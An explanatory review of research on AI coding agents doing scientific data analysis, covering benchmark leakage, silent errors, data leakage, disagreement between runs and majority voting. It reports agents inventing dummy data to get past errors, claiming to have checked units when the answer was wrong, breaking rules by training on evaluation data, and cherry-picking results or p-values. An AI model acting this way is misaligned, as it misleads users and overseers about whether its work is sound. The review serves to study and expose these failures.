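Terminal-Bench-Science reduces these risks by running a reference solution and having specialists review each task. The reference run shows that the tests accept at least one solution, but the reviewers must judge whether that solution is scientifically right.

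Contributors develop Terminal-Bench tasks in public on GitHub, so tasks and solutions can leak into a later model's training data. Epoch AI notes that the files contain a *canary string*, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for in their training data. This helps only if developers run the search and remove the files, and it won't catch reworded copies. The risk grows the longer the tasks stay public, so it is greater for Fable 5.2 than it was for Opus 5. Nothing indicates that leaks produced the recent gains, but new tasks would be a better test of those gains.

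Selecting tasks for difficulty probably has a larger effect. The benchmark's makers chose tasks that challenged the strongest models of the time, mainly Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose two models each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and whether one solves a task is unrelated to whether the other does. If reviewers keep only the tasks that the first model fails, it will score 0% and the second will still score 50%.

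The actual selection was much milder, but it also made Opus 5 and Sol look worse than they were. Some of the jump from 30% to 68% may come from testing a model that wasn't used to choose the tasks. The selection can't explain the 22-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's tests, because the benchmark was already public when both came out. The benchmark's next version will use harder tasks chosen with newer models, so scores will probably fall even though agents are improving.

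Because benchmark tasks are selected, a 75% score also does not mean that agents get a quarter of ordinary analyses wrong. Routine work includes many easier tasks, but also vague requests that benchmark reviewers would have rejected. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark closer to this kind of work. Its 100 routine tasks use raw experimental data from a field where failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations are common.

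## How often does the code run and still give the wrong answer?

In a September 2026 test on official European statistics, between 21% and 65% of the programs that ran without an error gave a wrong answer. The rate depended mainly on how much information the model had about the dataset. Telling the model why a program had failed made no measurable difference.

### Thirty questions about Eurostat data

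Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Some asked for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates, others for household consumption as a share of GDP or for a ranking of countries. Every question named the dataset to use. The model wrote a Python program that downloaded the figures, did any necessary calculation and printed the answer in a fixed format.

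Necula compared four conditions. In the *question only* condition, the model had one attempt and no information about the dataset beyond its name. The *card* condition added a short description of the dataset's fields, codes and units. In the *card with messages* condition, the model had up to three attempts and received a message about what had gone wrong after each failure. The *blind retries* condition also allowed three attempts with the card, but after a failure the harness sent the original request again. Necula ran every question three times in each condition, for a total of 360 runs.

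An answer counted as exactly correct if the program ran, used the right dataset and filters, and returned a result with the right shape, values and unit.

| Condition | Ran, out of 90 | Exactly correct | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71 | 25 (27.8%) | 35% |
| Card | 69 | 46 (51.1%) | 67% |
| Card with messages | 90 | 69 (76.7%) | 77% |
| Blind retries | 87 | 69 (76.7%) | 79% |

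The last column matters most to a user, who can see whether a program ran but not whether its answer is right. It is related to the others by

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{ran}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ran}),$$

which for the question alone gives 0.789 × 0.352 = 0.278.

The card nearly doubled the chance that a program that ran gave the right answer, but it did not make programs more likely to run. Eurostat labels sexes, age groups and units with short codes, and a program that uses the wrong one can still get a number back. Programs used wrong filters in 39 of the 90 runs without the card and in four with it. The estimate of the card's benefit is rough because there were only 30 questions, and its 95% interval is 9 to 38 points.

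These rates are probably higher than a current agent's would be. Necula turned off Sonnet 5's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and never showed the model the output of a program that ran without error. An agent could have found many of the codes by printing a few rows of the data first.

### Why the error messages made no difference

Many of the mistakes produced no message. When a program returned the answer in the wrong unit, the harness accepted it and the run ended. In the condition with messages, 21 wrong answers remained, and 15 of them had the wrong shape or unit.

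Many of the visible failures were slips that a fresh attempt would usually avoid. In the card condition, 21 programs failed to run, 15 of them only because they imported `sys`, a standard Python module that Necula's safety checker did not allow. When the model received messages, it got 14 of the 20 runs it retried right (70%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) when it retried blind. The messages may have helped a few more programs to run, since all 20 eventually ran, compared with 13 of the 15 retried blind. The 95% interval for the difference in correct answers is −12 to 13 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

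Retrying also helped less than the table suggests. First attempts produced 55 of the 69 correct answers in the condition with messages, and 59 in the condition with blind retries. The card condition produced only 46, although the model's first prompt was the same in all three conditions, so that difference is presumably chance. Retries added 14 correct answers in the first condition and 10 in the second, or about 16 and 11 percentage points, rather than the 25.6 points between the totals. They were still good value, because the whole experiment cost about $6.50 in model fees.

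Necula cites two studies from 2024 with mixed results on *self-repair*, where a model corrects its own program after seeing what went wrong. Chen, Lin, Schärli and Zhou found that models can improve their code when they see test results or run-time messages. Olausson and colleagues found that the gains are often modest after allowing for the extra computation that repairs need, and are limited by models' poor feedback on their own code. The Eurostat result is consistent with the first study, because a failed test can reveal a wrong answer, whereas the messages in Necula's study covered only crashes, banned code and badly formatted output.

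Fixing the error that stopped a program can also leave it running but giving the wrong answer. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Seven models wrote them for programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, and some of the models got feedback and tried again. Depending on the type of crash, 20% to 34% of the crashing programs then ran but gave wrong output, while only 4% to 10% passed all the tests. The rest still failed to run. For every type of crash, wrong output was at least two and a half times as common as a correct program.

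Contest problems come with tests that catch wrong output, but most data analyses have no such tests, so the same repairs would have left silent errors. The study used mostly small models and none of today's leading ones, so current agents probably repair many more of these programs correctly.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

Necula first ran the experiment with an incomplete *output contract*, the part of the prompt that specifies the format of the answer. The scoring program required each country in a ranking to appear under the name `code`, but the prompt omitted this requirement, and the model used Eurostat's name, `geo`. The prompt also omitted the requirement to write the unit as "million euro" instead of Eurostat's code, `CP_MEUR`.

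Under this contract, the condition with messages scored 53.3%, 23.4 points below its score under the complete contract. When Necula rescored the original answers and accepted a country code under any name, the score rose to 74.4%, so almost all of the gap came from formatting. The incomplete contract would have changed a conclusion, because the benefit of messages and retries over the card alone was not statistically significant with the original scoring.

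Silent errors are also common in human work, including the answer keys used in tests. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of two widely used tests of database queries, which found errors in 62.8% of the reference queries released for Spider 2.0-Snow and in 52.8% of those for BIRD Mini-Dev. The errors usually occurred because the people who wrote the queries had misread the data or the structure of the database.

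### Stronger and weaker agents

Argo-Bench avoids disputed answer keys by simulating a food-delivery company, so its makers know the true values. The agent has a Python sandbox and 235 tables of company records. The 210 tasks include banning fraudulent accounts, forecasting costs and producing tables for dashboards.

The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of the tasks. Of the dashboard tables that met the structural requirements, 66.9% scored zero for their values. Nine of the models averaged below 35 points, so the 66.9% is not an estimate for the best agents. But the data were unusually clean, because Tomitsuka and colleagues deliberately left out the obsolete tables and conflicting figures that real companies accumulate.

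*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) found a high rate of silent errors in astrophysics with a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. It tested CMBAgent, an agent system for cosmology. Fourteen of the tasks used CAMB, a program that calculates the expected properties of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Without CAMB's documentation, 62% of runs produced a valid output file, but 47% of all runs had broadly correct settings and wrong numbers, so about three-quarters of the valid files were wrong in this way. Documentation raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.85. Necula's card had a smaller effect in the same direction.

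### Wrong rows

Arithmetic causes few of the silent errors. Sourati and colleagues examined 790 wrong values that agents gave when working alone. In every group of models, at least 61% came from choosing the wrong data or misreading outside evidence such as documents and web pages, while 8% to 12% came from arithmetic.

An agent may start from the wrong source or population. Necula gives the example of using nominal GDP, which includes inflation, instead of real GDP. If output grows by 1% and prices rise by 3%, the nominal series shows growth of about 4%. Both series come from Eurostat and cover the same countries and years, so nothing about the download looks wrong.

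An agent can also choose the right data source but filter it incorrectly. Agents often try out code on part of a large file, for example by calling `df.head(1000)`, which returns the first 1,000 rows. If that call stays in the final program, the analysis covers only those rows, which may all come from one region if the file is sorted by region. *POSEIDON* (2026) tells its reviewers to look for this fault in the reference programs it uses to train agents, but allows the call when the task asks for the top few results.

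Agents often apply the wrong filters in scientific work. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that on TerraBench, a set of 403 tasks using Earth data, agents were much better at choosing the right tool than at getting an acceptable number from it. More than 84% of their numerical results fell outside the allowed tolerance, and a main cause was giving the tool the wrong region, period or parameters. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of long bioinformatics analyses, the most common failure for every agent was submitting far more or far fewer results than the task required.

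Faulty joins add or remove rows when a program combines two tables. Suppose a list of employment offices has two in region A and one in region B. If a program joins this list to the two-region table from the first section, region A appears twice, and the national unemployment rate comes out as 5.1% instead of 4.6%. A join can also drop every region whose name is spelled differently in the second table. The risk grows with the number of tables, and a single transaction in a large company's records may involve ten or more.

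### Wrong units and wrong quantities

CMBAgent made one of its largest errors with the CAMB documentation available. CAMB calculates a value $C_\ell$ for each angular scale $\ell$ on the sky, where a larger $\ell$ means finer detail. By default it returns

$$D_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)}{2\pi}\,C_\ell,$$

because cosmologists usually plot the results this way. One task needed $C_\ell$ itself, which requires the option `raw_cl=True`. Most runs left it out. At $\ell = 800$ the extra factor is about 102,000, in line with the error of roughly 100,000 that Rawat and Flek report. The documentation did not specify which convention this task needed, so access to it could not prevent the mistake.

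A wrong denominator can be harder to spot. If half the population is in the labour force and 5% of the labour force is unemployed, dividing the number of unemployed people by the whole population gives 2.5%, which is a believable unemployment rate.

A note in an agent's output that the units have been checked is weak evidence that they are correct. *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026) describes an agent that calculated a black hole's Eddington ratio, which is its brightness divided by the brightness at which radiation would push infalling gas away. The agent reported 560, with a note that it had confirmed the formula and the units, but the correct value was about 0.5. This example was selected from the output of agents deliberately set up to be too trusting or to verify little, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

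Other programs calculate a number correctly but misrepresent what it measures. Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent the distances and redshifts of exploding stars and asked it to estimate two quantities, one of them the Hubble constant $H_0$, the present expansion rate of the universe. Such data relate a star's apparent brightness $m$ to its true brightness $M$ by

$$m = M - 5\log_{10} H_0 + 5\log_{10} D + \text{constant},$$

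where $D$ depends on the redshift and the contents of the universe. Only the combination $M - 5\log_{10} H_0$ affects the prediction. If $H_0$ is higher and $M$ changes to compensate, every predicted value of $m$ stays the same, so the data cannot determine $H_0$ without a separate measurement of $M$.

CMBAgent reported $H_0$ as a measurement anyway. Its result only reflected the starting assumption that every value from 50 to 90 was equally likely. A uniform distribution over that range has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of $40/\sqrt{12} \approx 11.5$, so the result would look reasonable because real measurements are close to 70. The prompt that Rawat and Flek published explicitly asks for a fit of $H_0$, although they count fitting it as a departure from the task. The agent's failure was that it didn't warn the user that these data could not determine $H_0$.

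Stronger models still make mistakes in method. *ScienceIDE* (2026) examined failures by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on 85 difficult tasks in scientific code. On one task, both models wrote code that ran but left out a rule for when to keep the previous time step. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that better models make fewer errors in choosing variables and the scope of the data, but still make errors in choosing or implementing a method. If that pattern continues, a growing share of silent errors will take knowledge of statistics or the subject to recognise.

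### Leakage between training and test data

An analyst measures how well a predictive model works by fitting it to training data and then trying it on separate test data. *Leakage* occurs when the training process uses information about the outcome that would not be available in real use. A program with leakage still runs normally, but the accuracy it reports is usually too high.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a project that predicted when programmers would remove lines of code. The researchers first put some files in the training set and others in the test set. The model's concordance was 0.83, meaning that it correctly predicted which of two comparable lines would be removed first 83% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the concordance fell to 0.72, so a third of the apparent advantage over guessing disappeared.

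The leak arose because programmers often add lines to several files in a single update, and those lines tend to have the same outcome. Splitting the data by file put some of these related lines in the training set and others in the test set. Splitting by update instead gave a score of 0.75, close to the score on later data. The researchers had become suspicious when a related model scored 0.92 on a similar scale, which their other analyses could not explain.

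Leakage was widespread in research before agents began writing the code. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors across 30 scientific fields. One frequent cause is preparing the data before splitting them into training and test sets. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare outcome by blending similar real ones. If a program does this before the split, an artificial example in the training set may nearly duplicate a real one in the test set. Even steps that never use the outcome, such as rescaling a column, can bias the measured accuracy in either direction, according to research cited in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026).

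The correct order of steps is well known but rare in published code, so models trained on that code may well repeat the mistake. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) found leakage in two open-source systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Both systems are now old, and newer models may make this mistake less often. An agent that tries several programs and keeps the one with the highest test score will also tend to keep one with leakage, because leakage raises the score.

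### Invented data

An agent can also make up data that it cannot find. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had agents analyse Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. They divided the work into three stages and ran each 219 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowing up to five corrections. The agents created dummy data in 23 of the 657 runs (3.5%), 15 of them in the first stage and four in each of the other two. The researchers caught the dummy data because they compared every output with a reference solution.

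The loop may encourage this behaviour, since inventing a table is one way to make an error message go away. Here is an example for the two-region file:

```python
try:
    df = pd.read_csv("regions.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    df = pd.DataFrame({"labour_force": [50000, 50000],
                       "unemployment_rate": [0.05, 0.06]})
```

If the file is in another folder, the program continues with invented figures and prints a national unemployment rate of 5.5%. Programmers legitimately use this kind of fallback when they test software, so the code that models are trained on contains many examples of it. In an analysis, it is safer to let the program stop when the file is missing.

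Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro also produce artificial or placeholder output. In *OmicsBench*, such output made up 20% of Grok 4.3's classified failures and at most 7% of any other agent's. These are shares of failures, so the rates per run are lower.

Answers from memory are harder to detect, because they may be right. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 193 questions from a test of discovery in single-cell biology. The researchers could settle only 22 by calculating a reference statistic from the supplied data. When they altered or removed the data, some answers stayed the same even without the data they should have depended on. A wrong analysis can also reach the right number by luck, a caveat that *BioStudyBench* (2026) gives about its own pass rates.

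### Errors that one language reports and another hides

The most common visible errors in Nogueira and colleagues' collection were simple. More than half of the C++ programs that failed to compile lacked a line that loads a library, and many programs in all four languages mixed incompatible data types. A compiler rejects these programs before they can produce a number, so at worst they waste an attempt.

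Other mistakes cause an error only in some programming languages. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space overflows, often becoming an unrelated number. Rust checks for overflow while a program is being tested and stops the program when it happens. Overflow made up 44% of the run-time errors in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. In those three languages, a program normally continues with the wrong number after an overflow, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that the models made the mistake less often.

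The same pattern appeared when the input was badly formatted. Java and Rust programs tended to stop, while C and C++ programs often skipped the irregularity and calculated with the wrong values.

Whole numbers in Python, the usual language for data analysis, can grow to any size, but those in NumPy, the library that most Python analysis relies on, have a fixed size. Adding two columns of large numbers in NumPy can therefore overflow and produce negative totals without an error message.

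## Do repeated runs agree, and does agreement mean the answer is right?

Running the same analysis several times is an easy way to look for silent errors. Runs often disagree, because many questions can be answered by several defensible methods and agents don't always choose the same one. Runs also quite often make the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right only when a shared mistake is unlikely.

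### Several defensible methods

Human analysts disagree too. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Each team had to decide, for example, which differences between players to adjust for and which statistical model to use. Such choices are called *researcher degrees of freedom*. Ten choices, each with two reasonable options, allow 1,024 different analyses. A published paper usually reports only a few, so readers can't tell whether another reasonable analysis would have led to a different conclusion.

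Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI analysts in 4,946 runs, using four models and three datasets, one of them the referee data. They fixed the estimand in advance, so runs could not differ merely by measuring different quantities. Another model audited the trace of each run, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed. The runs that passed still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect on a question about television news and political views.

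In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced such disagreements to particular choices. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked how six features of the market, including trading volume, had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade. The question didn't specify which of these two quantities to estimate.

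| Market feature | Range of the middle half of estimates (points per year) | Most influential choice | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | How to compute the measure | 17% |
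| Realised spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

A single choice explained most of the variance for three of the six features, and arguably for a fourth, volatility. Among agents that made the same choice for volatility, the middle half of estimates spanned at most 0.12 points, compared with 0.54 across all agents, so a few extreme estimates probably account for much of the remaining variance. The other two features had no dominant choice.

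The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents and revised their work. Although 42% switched to a different measure, the spread of results hardly changed. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the middle of the group and 40% moved away from it.

In the last stage, the agents read the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents whose measures converged. But for trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. This looks much more like copying than like resolving a disagreement. Repeated runs are therefore more informative when the agents can't see each other's work.

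Even separate runs can agree because the model tends to make the same choices. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone using only Codex would have seen almost every run agree that volume had fallen, with little sign that the result depended on the choice of measure. All 150 Claude agents also fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions worked with relative changes. The wording of the task may have encouraged trend lines, but the spread among the agents probably still understates the range of reasonable results.

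Some choices that affect the results are so small that few people would call them methods. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write programs to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each combination of settings was tried ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Even in the attempts that used a *temperature* of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next token, the same model could produce different estimates from the same prompt.

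The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander link to differences in data preparation, such as how a program ordered tied records or whether it kept records that named no organisation. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The models could not run and revise their code, so agents, which can, might do better.

Newer models may make fewer careless choices when preparing data, but they can't remove the disagreement about trading volume unless they ask the user what the question means.

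### Steering the conclusion

If reasonable analyses give different answers, a user can push an agent towards the answer they prefer. Bertran and colleagues tested this with five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to search through many analyses for support.

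The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the last version than with the "implausible" one, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible made much less difference. The audit rejected more than half of the runs that had been told to seek support and less than a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

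An agent can also change its conclusion when its estimates stay the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did 20 runs with neutral instructions and 20 with instructions to select the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis.

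| | Neutral | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Code: estimates significantly in its favour | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly in its favour | 23.4% | 24.7% |

The increase in Claude Code's favourable estimates could be due to chance. Its verdicts could change so much because roughly ten of the about 53 estimates in each neutral run were already significantly in the hypothesis's favour, so it had plenty to choose from when told to select supporting results.

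Claude Code was following its instructions, so its conclusion would mainly mislead readers who haven't seen the prompt. Just telling the agents that they were researchers who believed the hypothesis had little effect. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and both increases could be due to chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to plans that lacked an explicit decision rule, such as declaring support only if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. With neutral instructions, 11 of the 20 plans contained a rule, and none of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. When the agent was told to select supporting results, only eight plans contained one.

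However, missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Of the 18 runs that supported the hypothesis, at most 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported it. An agent told to find support can write a lenient rule or ignore a strict one. It would be safer for the user to set the rule before the agent sees the data, and to publish the prompt with the code, as Bertran and colleagues recommend.

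### Listing the choices instead of sampling them

Repeated runs are an inefficient way to find out which choices matter, because most runs turn up the same few. Gao and Xiao therefore built a system in which one agent lists the choices that the analysts of a published study could have made. A second agent rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate. A third writes a program that runs combinations of the most important remaining choices, and a fourth reviews the program.

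Ten published studies were reanalyzed, with 1,755 analyses in total and a median cost of $56 per study. The effects usually kept their published direction but often lost their statistical significance. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another valid definition, so readers assessing that study can focus on which definition is more appropriate.

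The 58% counts every analysis equally, even when several are nearly identical, and leaves out any choice the first agent failed to list, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true.

### The same mistake every time

Other questions have a right answer, but repeated runs can still agree on a wrong one. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public data from 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and compared its work with the published analysis. In nine of the runs, the agent received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own plan and carried it out.

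One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs included only 5,794. The researchers traced the difference to a strict inequality, such as "<" instead of "≤", which excluded the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. Two of the three Claude versions they tested made this mistake in every run, six runs in total. A majority vote among the nine runs would have produced the wrong number.

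The mistake made little difference here, because the median time to reach 70 letters was about 2.03 years with either group of eyes. It was also partly due to the request, which didn't specify what to do at the boundary. When the researchers supplied a full written plan, seven of the eight runs that finished used the right 5,978 eyes.

The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of a statistical model and explained why, but several runs included it anyway. The model estimated how strongly an eye's vision at the start affected its chance of reaching 70 letters, and the published figure was 1.434. Four of the eight runs came within 0.01 of that figure, and the other four gave between 1.21 and 1.27. A vote among the runs would have been tied, but a user who saw all eight numbers would have known that something was wrong.

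Repeating an analysis can't reveal a step that every run leaves out. None of the runs tested the statistical model's main assumption, which the data violated. The agent was able to do such tests, and did them in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked it to.

### What a vote can fix

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If three runs are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

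$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.343 + 0.441 \approx 78\%.$$

If the runs always succeed or fail together, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

Agreement is stronger evidence of a right answer when runs fail independently. If each run is right 70% of the time, three independent runs are all right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right about 93% of the time. If the runs always fail together, they always agree, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell from them which case applies.

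In practice, some questions are easier for a model than others. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, which still averages 70%. A majority vote over three runs raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but lowers it to 43% on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 71%. With 101 runs, accuracy on the hard half falls to about 16% and overall accuracy to 58%. Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, so it lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong.

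Voting tolerates more wrong answers when the answers are numbers and the mistakes are random slips, because the wrong numbers will usually differ from each other. The right number can then win with less than half of the votes. But a shared misunderstanding produces the same wrong number each time, as with the 5,794 eyes.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority result is used. The method is most valuable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

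Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

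$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j).$$

The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many.

Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot to check for 180. One of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, so they blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than the wording. They concluded only that voting would be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it was useless.

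*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by five coding agents, using many models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

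Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for the method. But one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one program.

The remaining failures are consistent with a single shared mistake. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. If those 18 programs share a mistake that affects the same 419 inputs, 31% of all possible groups of three would contain at least two of them and fail on those inputs. The average across all groups would then be 131 failures, which matches what Ron and colleagues measured. On those inputs, voting would lower the chance of failure only from 38% for a single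 program to 31%.

### Asking different models

Using models from several companies should make shared mistakes less common, and Gao and Xiao's results suggest it at least brings in different methods. But models still make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, though comparing the vote with that model slightly favors the single model, because a user may not know in advance which one is best.

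This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, possibly because better models make fewer random slips, so more of their remaining mistakes come from hard or misleading questions.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasts have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

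$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}.$$

If three models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts removes only 15% of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.2, which is in the range that the study gives for human forecasters, it would remove 53%. But some of the models' correlation doesn't reflect a shared flaw, because an event that nobody could have predicted makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

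### Keeping the best run

When a program can score the results, a user can keep the best run instead of taking a vote. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a model that predicts flight delays. They measured quality as the chance that the model ranks a delayed flight above one that left on time. In the main experiment, they ran each of six combinations of agent and language model 52 times.

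Choosing the best of three runs typically raised this measure by 0.008. That is a useful gain for two extra attempts, because the best run that followed the rules scored only 0.055 above the starting model (0.770 compared with 0.715).

It only works if someone removes the runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke them, for example by training on the evaluation data, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. The models also kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting model when tested on flights from the following year.

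A few runs are not enough to choose reliably between agents. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. Comparing three runs of each favoured the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that a reliable comparison would need about 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Running the agent on shuffled data

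Repeated runs are more informative when the user also tests the agent on data with a known answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does this by shuffling each column separately. The columns keep their values, but any relationship between them disappears, so an agent asked whether one variable affects another should find no evidence that it does.

One study tested an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), in 100 runs on the real data and 100 on shuffled data. Both sets of runs included changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst's answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, renaming columns or telling the agent which answer the user expects.

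A "yes" has to pass two checks. The average score on the real data must be clearly above 50, and the scores on real and shuffled data must be clearly different. If $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{shuffled}}$ describe how the two sets of scores are distributed, their overlap is

$$\int \min\bigl(f_{\text{real}}(x), f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\bigr)\,dx,$$

which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require an overlap below 0.2.

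Five datasets passed both checks. Another five failed both, but the agent may not have made a mistake, because "no" may be the right answer to those questions. The eleventh, about school class sizes, passed on its average score of 55.8 but failed on its overlap of 0.28. A dataset about mortgages had a slightly lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10. Judged by the averages alone, the school result would have looked at least as trustworthy as the mortgage result.

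On each of the 11 datasets, at least one run on the real data answered yes. A user who ran the agent once could therefore have received a confident "yes" to any of the questions, including the six where the evidence didn't support it.

The agent sometimes gave a strong "yes" on shuffled data. In some of these runs it interpreted statistical significance incorrectly, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Five independent tests on pure noise have a 23% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level, so choosing the lowest p-value can easily create a false finding.

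Five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Asking an agent how stable a result is doesn't replace the extra runs. When a supervising agent estimated how many of 100 repeated analyses would give a more positive answer, its estimates correlated with the actual results at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

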